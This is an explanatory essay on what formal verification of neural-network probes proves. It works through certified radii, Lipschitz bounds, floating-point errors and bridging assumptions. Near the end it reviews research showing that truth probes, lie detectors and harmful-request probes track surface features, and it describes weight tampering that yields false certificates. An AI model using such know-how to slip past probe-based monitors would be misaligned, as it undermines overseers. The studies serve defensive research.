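# What formal verification of a probe's decision boundary does and does not establish

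## What a probe is and what a verifier can prove about it

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate lists, called internal activations, often hold information that never appears in the final output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to detect one concept. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually produced by an automatic tool, to show that a program has some property on every input in a range, including inputs nobody tried. A probe is a small program, so these tools apply to it. But a proof about the probe need not be a proof about the concept, because connecting the two requires assumptions that the tools do not check.

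Suppose a network drives a car from a front camera. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each camera frame into a vector of, say, 512 activations, called the latent. The rest of the network turns the latent into steering and braking. To find out whether the network has registered an obstacle in the lane, an engineer collects ten thousand frames, asks people to label each one 1 (obstacle ahead) or 0 (clear), runs the frames through the encoder, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the latent. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·z + b, and outputs 1 when the result is positive. Its decision boundary is the set of latents where the result is zero, a flat surface that divides the latent space in two. A probe with a hidden layer has a bent boundary.

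The oracle is whatever determines whether an obstacle is really there. On a public road it is human judgement, and in a simulator it is the record of where every object is. The labels are a finite sample of the oracle's answers and may contain mistakes. Consulting the oracle may be slow, and people may disagree about whether something like a drifting plastic bag is an obstacle, but in principle the oracle has an answer for every frame the camera could produce.

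A safety argument needs something like this probe because safety rules refer to things in the world. "Brake when there is an obstacle ahead" is a rule about the road, but the software receives only pixels. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short program computes factorials. The factorial has a mathematical definition, so Turing could prove that his program matched it. Nobody has such a definition of a cat in a photograph, so verification of neural networks aims at narrower properties, such as that small changes to the input do not change the output. A probe seems to avoid this problem by standing in for the word "obstacle". The rule then becomes "whenever the probe's answer is 1, the braking output exceeds a threshold". This is a statement about functions with known weights, so a tool can prove or refute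 it.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of powerful AI should supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They rank ways of writing the specification from level 0 (there is none) to level 7 (it encodes everything people might want). At level 4, the top layer of the specification is written in logic, and uninterpreted neural components beneath it connect human concepts to physical states. A probe for "obstacle ahead" would be one of these components, and any errors it made would carry over into the guarantee.

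Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme with the same outlook, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that in November 2025 he dropped a planned phase of dedicated machine-learning research because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for modelling and proof. The programme runs until late 2027, and its first field of application is now cybersecurity. Ammann thinks timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Ammann also remarks that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which bears directly on probes.

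### The verification query

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and checks whether the property holds at every point of the region. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the region as a condition on the input x and the property as f(N(x)) > 0, where N is the network and f maps its output to a single number. For the engineer's probe, the region might be all latents that differ from a given latent by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, and the property might be w·z + b > 0. If the property holds throughout the region, the probe's answer is 1 for every latent in it.

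The tool can prove that the property holds over the region, find a counterexample (a specific point in the region where the property fails), or run out of time without doing either. The proof is called a certificate.

The engineer can submit the probe alone with a region of latents, or join the encoder and probe into one network and submit that with a region of camera frames. The first query takes much less computation because the probe is small. The second excludes latents that no frame in the region produces, but the verifier has to analyze the whole encoder too.

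A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one, so that a final "not verified" guarantees that a counterexample exists. As Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, an incomplete verifier may return "not verified" either because the property is false or because the method was too loose to prove it. Complete verification is NP-complete for the usual networks, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true certified radius, which is the distance from a point within which the answer provably stays the same.

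Soundness depends on a verifier's code as well as its theory. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the yearly competition for these tools included 50 queries, called SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and the counterexamples are hard to find. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found all 50 counterexamples. With a tolerance of one millionth for rounding, the organisers counted 12 false proofs from NeuralSAT, the runner-up, and 18 from a third tool, CORA. They also found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because different hardware rounds differently. The mathematical half of the argument therefore requires some trust in software, though errors are easiest to catch in this half.

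### How the tools find an answer

Constraint solving treats the query as a system of equations and inequalities. The tool encodes the region, the network and the negation of the property, then looks for numbers that satisfy all of them together. If it finds some, they are a counterexample; if none exist, the property holds. The weighted sums in a network are linear and easy to handle. The difficulty comes from the activation functions, most often the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so the solver considers two cases for each. Once every ReLU has been assigned a case, the remaining problem is a linear program, which standard methods solve exactly. A probe with 128 hidden units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, too many to check one by one, so the solver fixes cases one at a time and abandons a branch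 as soon as its constraints contradict each other. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver of this type that is sound and complete for networks built from linear pieces. Marabou can also output its proof as a tree in which each leaf contains a short vector of numbers that proves the contradiction, so a separate checker can verify the result without trusting the solver.

Bound propagation pushes the whole region through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain every possible output. For example, if z lies between 0 and 1, then 2z − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU(2z − 1) lies between 0 and 1. If the bottom of the final range is above zero, the property holds. This is fast, but the ranges come out too wide. For instance, z − z is always 0, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms are the same z, so it gives −1 to 1. Better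 tools use linear inequalities instead of intervals, which fixes this example but still leaves some slack at any ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. When the lower bound is negative, the tool uses branch and bound. It picks one ReLU, makes one subproblem where the ReLU's input is negative and another where it is not, and recomputes the bounds for each. The original property holds once every subproblem has a positive lower bound. Ren and colleagues found that the bound nearly always rises from one split to the next, and by jumping over several splits at a time they cut average running time by 17 to 30 per cent on 500 image-classification problems.

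Albarghouthi's textbook presents constraint solving and bound propagation as separate families, one complete and one approximate. Branch and bound has blurred the line, since it uses approximate bounds inside a search that can be exhaustive, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on it, with the bounds computed on graphics processors. Their results for α,β-CROWN give an idea of the scale:

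| Network | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on 30-number sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks for images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

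A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query on VGG-16, some of which let only a single pixel vary, but failed to settle more than a third of the queries on transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy queries, which widens the gap, but a transformer's attention mechanism is also harder to bound than a ReLU. None of the competition's 25 benchmarks involves verifying a large language model.

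The network in the first row is the closest to a probe, since it is a small classifier on vectors that a much larger network produced. The tool settled all 1,080 queries within the limit of 20 seconds each. Getting an answer about a region of latents is therefore close to routine for a probe of that size, but getting one about the encoder and probe together may well be infeasible, depending on the encoder.

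### Two claims

Suppose the engineer gets her proof. Set beside the statement that the safety argument needs, it looks like this:

- Certificate: for all z in R, probe(z) = 1.
- Semantic claim: for all x in X, probe(encoder(x)) = oracle(x).

Here R is a region of latents and X is a set of camera frames. The oracle appears only in the second line, so the certificate does not depend on it. Suppose the labelling team had misread its instructions and marked wet roads instead of obstacles, and training had still produced the same weights. The verifier would return the same certificate, because nothing in the query refers to roads or obstacles. More generally, the certificate is equally valid whether the oracle agrees with the probe on every frame or disagrees on every frame, so it cannot on its own support the semantic claim.

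Verifying the encoder and probe together gives the certificate "for all x in B, probe(encoder(x)) = 1", where B is a region of frames. This is a stronger result than one about the probe alone because it covers inputs a camera could produce, but the verifier still has no oracle for the correct label.

Two further conditions would connect the certificate to the semantic claim. Let X contain only frames with an obstacle in the lane. If the encoder maps every frame in X into R, the certificate guarantees that the probe answers 1 on all of them. If the oracle also answers 1 on all of them, the two agree and the semantic claim holds on X. The certificate establishes neither condition. A tool can sometimes prove the first by propagating bounds through the encoder. It cannot prove the second, because nobody has written the oracle as a formula. (In a simulator the oracle is at least a program, but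 a query that included it would also have to include the image rendering.) A probe that always answers 1 is useless, so the engineer also needs a second region where the probe provably answers 0, and the encoder has to map frames of clear roads into it.

Unproved premises of this kind are bridging assumptions. Four of them recur whenever someone reads a certificate as a fact about the world:

- The labels express the concept. If the labellers marked every frame with brake lights in it, they trained a brake-light detector, and its certificates are certificates about brake lights.
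- The latent carries the concept. If the encoder gives the same latent to a grey car on a grey road and to the empty road, no probe can tell the two apart, however good its proof.
- The region matches the inputs that matter. R has to contain the latents of the frames in X, and X has to cover what the car will meet. R may also hold a great many latents that no frame ever produces, where a proof is worth nothing and a counterexample may be a false alarm.
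- The concept does not change inside the region. The distance from a point to the nearest point where the oracle's answer flips is the concept margin, and the certified region has to stay within it.

If the fourth assumption fails and R contains the latent of even one frame of clear road, a proof that the probe's answer is 1 everywhere in R is also a proof that the probe is wrong about that frame. A bigger certified region is therefore not always better, and a verifier that reports only the region's size does not show where it became too big.

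## A small probe verified by hand

If the engineer's latent had two activations instead of 512, the whole verification would fit on a page. Suppose the probe has weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = −5, and a frame containing an obstacle produces the latent z = (3, 2). The score is 3·3 + 4·2 − 5 = 12, which is positive, so the probe outputs 1.

### How far the answer holds

Shift the latent by a vector δ. The score changes by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that change is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖, where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. Here ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so a shift of length d lowers the score by at most 5d. The score stays positive while 5d < 12, which gives the certified radius:

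r = |w·z + b| / ‖w‖ = 12/5 = 2.4

The certified radius cannot be larger than 2.4, because a step of that length directly against w ends at (1.56, 0.08), where the score is exactly zero. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that linear classifiers have an exact certificate, at least in real arithmetic.

The 5 in the denominator is the probe's Lipschitz constant. The scores of any two latents differ by at most 5 times the distance between them, and latents that differ along w reach that limit, so 5 is the smallest valid constant. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant also works for any other classifier whose constant L is known. With several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant, gives the Euclidean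 radius as that gap divided by L√2.

A high score is not evidence of a large radius. Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score from 12 to 120 and the Lipschitz constant from 5 to 50, so the radius stays at 2.4. The probe still classifies every input as it did before.

Many verification queries use a box instead of a ball. In a box of half-width 1, each activation may move by up to 1 independently. The score is lowest at the corner (2, 1), where it has dropped by 3 + 4 = 7 to 5. The answer is therefore 1 throughout the box, and would remain 1 up to a half-width of 12/7, or about 1.71. Neither the largest certified box nor the largest certified ball contains the other, so a radius means little unless the engineer says how she measures distance.

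### From the latent back to the camera

A shift of 2.4 in latent space has no obvious meaning on the road. To get a radius in pixels, the engineer also needs the encoder's Lipschitz constant. When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most 20, the score changes by at most 20 × 5 = 100 per unit of distance between frames, and the radius at the input is 12/100 = 0.12.

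The certified radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps of brightness, a single value could change by 30 steps and stay within the radius. But a colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values. Raising all of them by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the frame by √921,600/255 ≈ 3.8, about thirty times the certified radius.

The probe's answer may well survive such a change, because 0.12 is only the radius that multiplying the constants can guarantee. Suppose the encoder is linear, stretches by 20 along the direction (4, −3) and leaves distances along (3, 4) unchanged. The probe ignores (4, −3), since 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. The combined constant is then 5, not 100, and the true radius at the input is 2.4, twenty times the certified one. The same loss can occur between any two layers inside the encoder. Multiplying the layers' constants amounts to assuming that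 the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues call the result overly pessimistic in typical networks, and general Lipschitz bounds are among the loosest available in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a more basic problem because standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between the vectors.

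Their one-dimensional case can be worked by hand. Take three tokens with values 0, t and −t, and set the learned weights to 1. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so it weights all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If its value increases slightly, weight moves towards t. When t is larger, the weight moves faster and between values that are further apart. The output's rate of change is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the rate.

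Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite again, as Kim and colleagues observe. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this limit as no real restriction, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs anyway. That is enough to show that a finite constant exists, but a certificate needs a small constant, and according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for attention grows with both the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

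Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a transformer loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. They modified attention so that a bound exists and kept every weight matrix under a fixed limit throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. With that encoder in front of it, the example probe would have a radius of roughly 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. They measure distance differently, but converting the units would still leave the radius far too small to be useful. A certificate has to use the proven bound, even though they suspect it is very loose because the largest activation they saw over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with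 148,480 in the baseline.

Certification has progressed further for image encoders. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of one and two billion parameters whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. They used orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect vectors without stretching them, and replaced attention and convolution with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 1 at any depth. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their larger model classified 41% of test images correctly, and 22.4% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 reached 57% and 41.2%.

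Progress on attention is mostly theoretical. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is provably 1 with respect to the token being processed, as long as the surrounding context stays fixed. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. This route may therefore give a usable radius at the input to an engineer who can design the encoder from scratch, but probably not to one who has to probe an existing language model.

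She can't get a larger radius at the input by rescaling either. Dividing every activation by 20 gives the encoder a constant of 1, but it also puts the latents 20 times closer together. The matching probe's radius falls from 2.4 to 0.12, so the radius at the input is still 0.12. To increase that radius, the encoder has to move obstacle frames away from clear ones without stretching everything else as much.

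### A probe with a hidden layer

For a probe with ReLUs, the minimum over a region takes more work than reading off a corner. Take

score = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2) − 0.5

on the region where z₁ lies between 2 and 3 and z₂ between 0 and 1. Interval bounds treat each term separately. The first ReLU's input, z₁ − z₂, lies between 1 and 3, and the second's, z₁ + z₂ − 2, lies between 0 and 2. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the score is at least 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is positive, so the probe's answer is 1 on the whole region.

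The exact minimum is higher. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so the score is (z₁ − z₂) + (z₁ + z₂ − 2) − 0.5 = 2z₁ − 2.5, which has a minimum of 1.5 at z₁ = 2. The interval method gave a smaller value because it doesn't account for the z₂ terms cancelling, as with z − z in the earlier example. It used z₂ = 1 in the first term and z₂ = 0 in the second.

Splitting the region gradually recovers the difference. If the tool splits the range of z₂ in half and bounds each half separately, the guaranteed minimum rises to 1.0. With n equal slices, it is 1.5 − 1/n.

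The Lipschitz method also gives a bound here. The hidden layer stretches every vector by √2, the ReLUs don't increase distances, and the final sum increases them by at most another factor of √2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The score is 2.5 at the centre of the region, (2.5, 0.5), and the corners are 0.71 away, so the score cannot fall below 2.5 − 2 × 0.71, or about 1.09, anywhere in the region. The table also gives each bound for a stricter probe whose constant term is −1.2 instead of −0.5.

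| Method | Guaranteed minimum | With constant −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Intervals, z₂ cut in half | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Lipschitz bound from the centre | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Exact | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The plain interval method returns "not verified" for the stricter probe, although the property is true. This probe is small enough to compute an exact answer instead. She can even draw the original probe's decision boundary, which consists of three straight pieces that meet at (1.25, 0.75) and (1.25, 1.25).

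### Two concepts, one certificate

These calculations don't use the labels, just as the verification query didn't use the wet-road labels. An error could therefore remain even if every calculation is exact.

If every obstacle in the ten thousand training frames happens to be a vehicle, a team labeling "obstacle in the lane" and a team labeling "vehicle in the lane" will produce identical files. The same training run with the same random seed then produces the same w and b for both teams, and the verifier returns the same certificate. A fallen tree in the lane is an obstacle but not a vehicle, so whichever answer the probe gives will be wrong for one of the two concepts, and the certificate cannot show which.

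The argument does not depend on trees. Suppose two oracles agree on every training input but differ on some input x. The probe's answer at x disagrees with at least one of them, so the semantic claim is false for at least one of the two concepts on any set of inputs that contains x. Any quantity computed from the weights alone, whether a radius, a minimum score or a complete map of the decision boundary, is the same in both cases, so a better verifier would not help.

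A few labelled trees would separate these two concepts, and the engineer should collect them. But for every frame left unlabelled, there is another concept that matches "obstacle" everywhere else and differs on that frame. Such concepts are contrived, and training may be unlikely to produce them because it favours some patterns over others, which is why networks generalise at all. However, the certificate does not cover this tendency, which can also favour the wrong concept. The shape of a car's rear end may well be easier to learn than the idea of something in the way, and researchers have found real probes that rely on a correlated feature of this sort.

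Brau and colleagues make the same distinction for certificates in general. They write that certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the ground truth while it runs, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

### What the certificate adds to a label

A certificate becomes informative about the concept once it is combined with the oracle's answer at a point. Suppose somebody has confirmed that the probe is right about a frame x₀. Let r be the certified radius there and m the concept margin, beyond which the oracle's answer can change. Take any frame x closer to x₀ than both r and m. Then:

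- probe(x) = probe(x₀), because x is within r;
- probe(x₀) = oracle(x₀), because somebody checked;
- oracle(x₀) = oracle(x), because x is within m.

So the probe is right at x, and by the same reasoning at every frame within min(r, m) of x₀. (“probe(x)” means the probe's answer on the encoder's output for x.) Testing alone shows only that the probe is right at the tested frame, and the certificate extends that result to every frame in a ball around it.

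With r = 0.12 and m = 0.5, the probe is right within 0.12, and a better certificate would extend that distance. If m is only 0.05, the probe is right within 0.05, and the certificate proves that it is wrong about some frame just past that distance. Researchers have measured this kind of error in a digit classifier.

The derivation has premises, and they differ a good deal in how well anyone can check them.

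The label at x₀ is the easiest to check, because a person can look at the frame again. If the label is wrong, the same three lines prove that the probe is wrong throughout the ball.

The margin m and the radius must also be measured in the same space. The oracle judges frames, so m is a distance between frames and should be compared with the radius in frame space, 0.12, not the radius in latent space, 2.4. The engineer could try to define a concept margin between latents instead, but if the encoder maps an obstacle frame and a clear frame to the same latent, that margin is meaningless because the oracle has no single answer for that latent.

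The concept margin m is the hardest premise to establish because labelled frames, however many, can only give an upper bound on it. For example, if a clear frame lies 0.8 away from x₀, then m is at most 0.8. A lower bound needs a different argument, such as that changing each pixel's brightness by one step cannot remove a car from a scene. That argument is convincing for a car twenty metres ahead but less so for a dark speck near the horizon.

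Certified robust accuracy, the standard score in this field and the measure behind the LipNeXt figures, is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Reading it as the share of inputs around which the model is right up to distance ε requires the same premise, usually unstated, that the concept margin is at least ε at each of those inputs.

### How many labels it would take

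One labelled point covers a small ball, so enough labelled points can cover a whole region. If the probe matches the label at each point, and the balls or boxes of guaranteed correctness leave no gap, this proves the semantic claim for the region, subject to the premises above.

Covering a region this way takes too many labelled points when the dimension is high. If each point guarantees correctness in a box of half-width 0.25, the box has sides of length 0.5. Two boxes fit along each edge of a cube with sides of length 1, so covering the cube takes 2^d boxes in d dimensions. Fewer cannot cover it, because each box has only 1/2^d of the cube's volume.

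In two dimensions that is 4 labels, in ten it is 1,024, and in thirty it is about a billion. The engineer's ten thousand labels would be enough for thirteen dimensions. Her real latent has 512 dimensions, which would need about 10¹⁵⁴ labels, and her camera frames have 921,600 dimensions. Euclidean balls require even more labels than boxes. In ten dimensions, it takes more than 400,000 balls of radius 0.25 to match the volume of the cube.

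The count could be far lower for real latents, which may not fill the cube. Frames of roads resemble one another, so their latents may cluster near a surface of far fewer dimensions, and the count would then depend mostly on the dimension of that surface. Relying on this lower count requires showing that every frame the car will meet produces a latent near the surface. This is the bridging assumption about regions again, and it is most likely to fail for unusual frames, which are the ones the safety argument is meant to cover.

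For a linear probe, the engineer needs the cover only because she gets the oracle's answers one at a time. She can compute the probe's answer at any latent from w·z + b.

### Arithmetic on a real computer

The proofs above also assume that the radius is computed with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. Rounding can even break simple properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic, does decrease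 in places when computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can make the example probe's certificate wrong about the deployed code. Suppose the code adds 2³⁰ to the weighted sum, subtracts 2³⁰ again and then applies the constant −5. In exact arithmetic the first two steps cancel, so the score at (3, 2) is still 12 and the certified radius is still 2.4. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2³⁰ are 128 apart, so adding the weighted sum of 17 to 2³⁰ gives 2³⁰ after rounding. The computed score is then −5, and the deployed probe outputs 0 at (3, 2), where the certified answer is 1.

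That error was deliberate, but smaller errors of the same kind are common. Jin and colleagues computed the exact radius for random linear classifiers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, then searched inside it for points where the answer flipped. They found such points for about half of the classifiers when they also measured distance in floating point, and for about 5% when they used a rigorous upper bound on the distance. The computed radius can be too large by as little as a digit in the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small amount from the radius is not a reliable fix, since they could construct a linear classifier for which subtracting 0.1 was not enough. Carrying a lower and an upper limit through every step of the calculation, always rounding outwards, reduced successful attacks to zero.

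The best evidence on whether this matters for an honest probe comes from Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray attacked the program from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), whose code is proved correct for real arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use, the search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then acted as an adversary who controls the weights, adding a huge constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next, like the 2³⁰ above. The altered digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier,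 which sorts small colour photographs, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%.

Murray also gives a correction. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the program that runs is not a Lipschitz function, and raising the Lipschitz constant cannot account for the error. The corrected method keeps the real-number network's constant, separately bounds how much rounding can change the output anywhere in the ball, and certifies an input only when the margin covers both the rounding error and the change the constant allows. It takes milliseconds per input on dense ReLU networks, which many probes are. So this premise can be proved, or nearly so, for the probe itself, since the theory is machine-checked but the Python program that applies it is not.

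The encoder is noisier. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much the answers of language-model probes depend on settings unrelated to the text, namely the number format and the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together). Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared their answers case by case between runs. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of answers flipped. In 32-bit arithmetic with only the batch size changed, none flipped in 201,960 comparisons.

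A certificate in latent space is useful for checking whether numerical noise can change the probe's answer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the latent by a median of about 1% of its length. For the latent (3, 2) that is 0.036, far inside the radius of 2.4. If the engineer had an upper limit on this movement instead of a median, and it was below 2.4, she could prove that batch size never changes the answer at this latent. She would not need a concept margin, because the claim is only about the probe's consistency and not about obstacles.

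Flips become more common once the model starts generating text. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of answers differed between runs. Nearly all of these flips occurred after rounding had led the model to choose a different word, so the two runs were producing different text. The flip rate was 12.9% where the texts had diverged and about 0.15% where they matched. Overall accuracy barely changed because flips in opposite directions cancelled out, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed most of this effect. The tasks were easy, sorting film reviews by sentiment and text messages into spam and not spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they face harder inputs with smaller margins. When the texts diverge, a certificate around one run's latent offers no protection, because the other run's latent comes from a different text and may lie well outside the certified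 ball.

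## Accurate probes that track the wrong thing

Since a certificate does not establish which concept a probe detects, the engineer will probably judge her probe by its accuracy on labelled frames kept out of training. A high score on those frames does not establish that the probe detects obstacles either. Held-out frames usually come from the same collection as the training frames, so any feature that accompanies obstacles in one set also accompanies them in the other, and a probe that detects that feature instead will score just as high.

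### Probes trained without their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how large this problem is for images. They trained linear probes on latents from the last stage of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from Broden, a collection of photographs with outlines of the objects. For each concept, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each. Each latent has far more activations than there were training images, so a flat boundary separated every training set perfectly and training accuracy was uninformative. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on the test images.

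They then trained a second set of probes without any example of the concept. For "horse", they ran the standard probe over horse-free images until it had wrongly flagged 50, then trained a new probe to tell those 50 from other horse-free images. Across the 148 concepts, the new probes averaged 74% on the original test. Their directions in latent space were close to those of the standard probes, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). By comparison, the similarity between the probes for two related concepts, sink and toilet, was only 0.44.

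The first probe picked the images for the second, so those images already scored high along its direction. Some resemblance would therefore appear even if that direction were the right one and the errors were noise. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images avoids this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used random backgrounds, so that a horse might stand in a kitchen. In this series of runs, the standard probes' average accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the drop may come from the encoder, which may represent such unusual images badly.

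Visualisations suggest that the "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there marks an outdoor photograph. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, had also trained probes on Broden and found that they generalised poorly to other photographs.

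Training a probe to match the object outlines made it depend less on the background, and it scored 59% on images with random backgrounds. It scored only 63% on ordinary images, so anyone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected it. Giving each feature the same weight at every position raised its accuracy to 61% with random backgrounds and 73% on ordinary images.

### Truth, lies and harmful requests

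Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a flexible language model probe might simply memorise its labels. Their control task assigns each word a random label and uses that label every time the word occurs. If a probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the latent. The check catches memorisation but not correlated features. A horse probe that detects pasture could pass by doing well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

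Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms, so the held-out score could not be used to tell which layers' probes would also work on negated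 sentences.

Rewording a question can make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, across five model architectures. Changing the task has a similar effect. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found little similarity between truth probes trained on different tasks. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or".

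Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for features that published lie detectors track instead of truth. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13), which breaks the instruction, and a wrong one appears as [11], which follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, as truthful answers in ordinary training data usually do. A new probe whose training data included instructions to answer falsely scored 1.000 on this test.

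In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model is given a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are therefore the same label. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama-3.1-8B, each on ally trials under a different system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials under one of those prompts. But on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 as a detector of the true bit and the other had 0.080.

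A probe trained to detect harmful requests can learn a shallow feature instead of harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data but caught only 0 to 43% of the requests in two unseen harmful collections. They then made harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37% of these as harmless, but 83 to 100% after a language model rephrased them, so the probes had been responding largely to phrasing.

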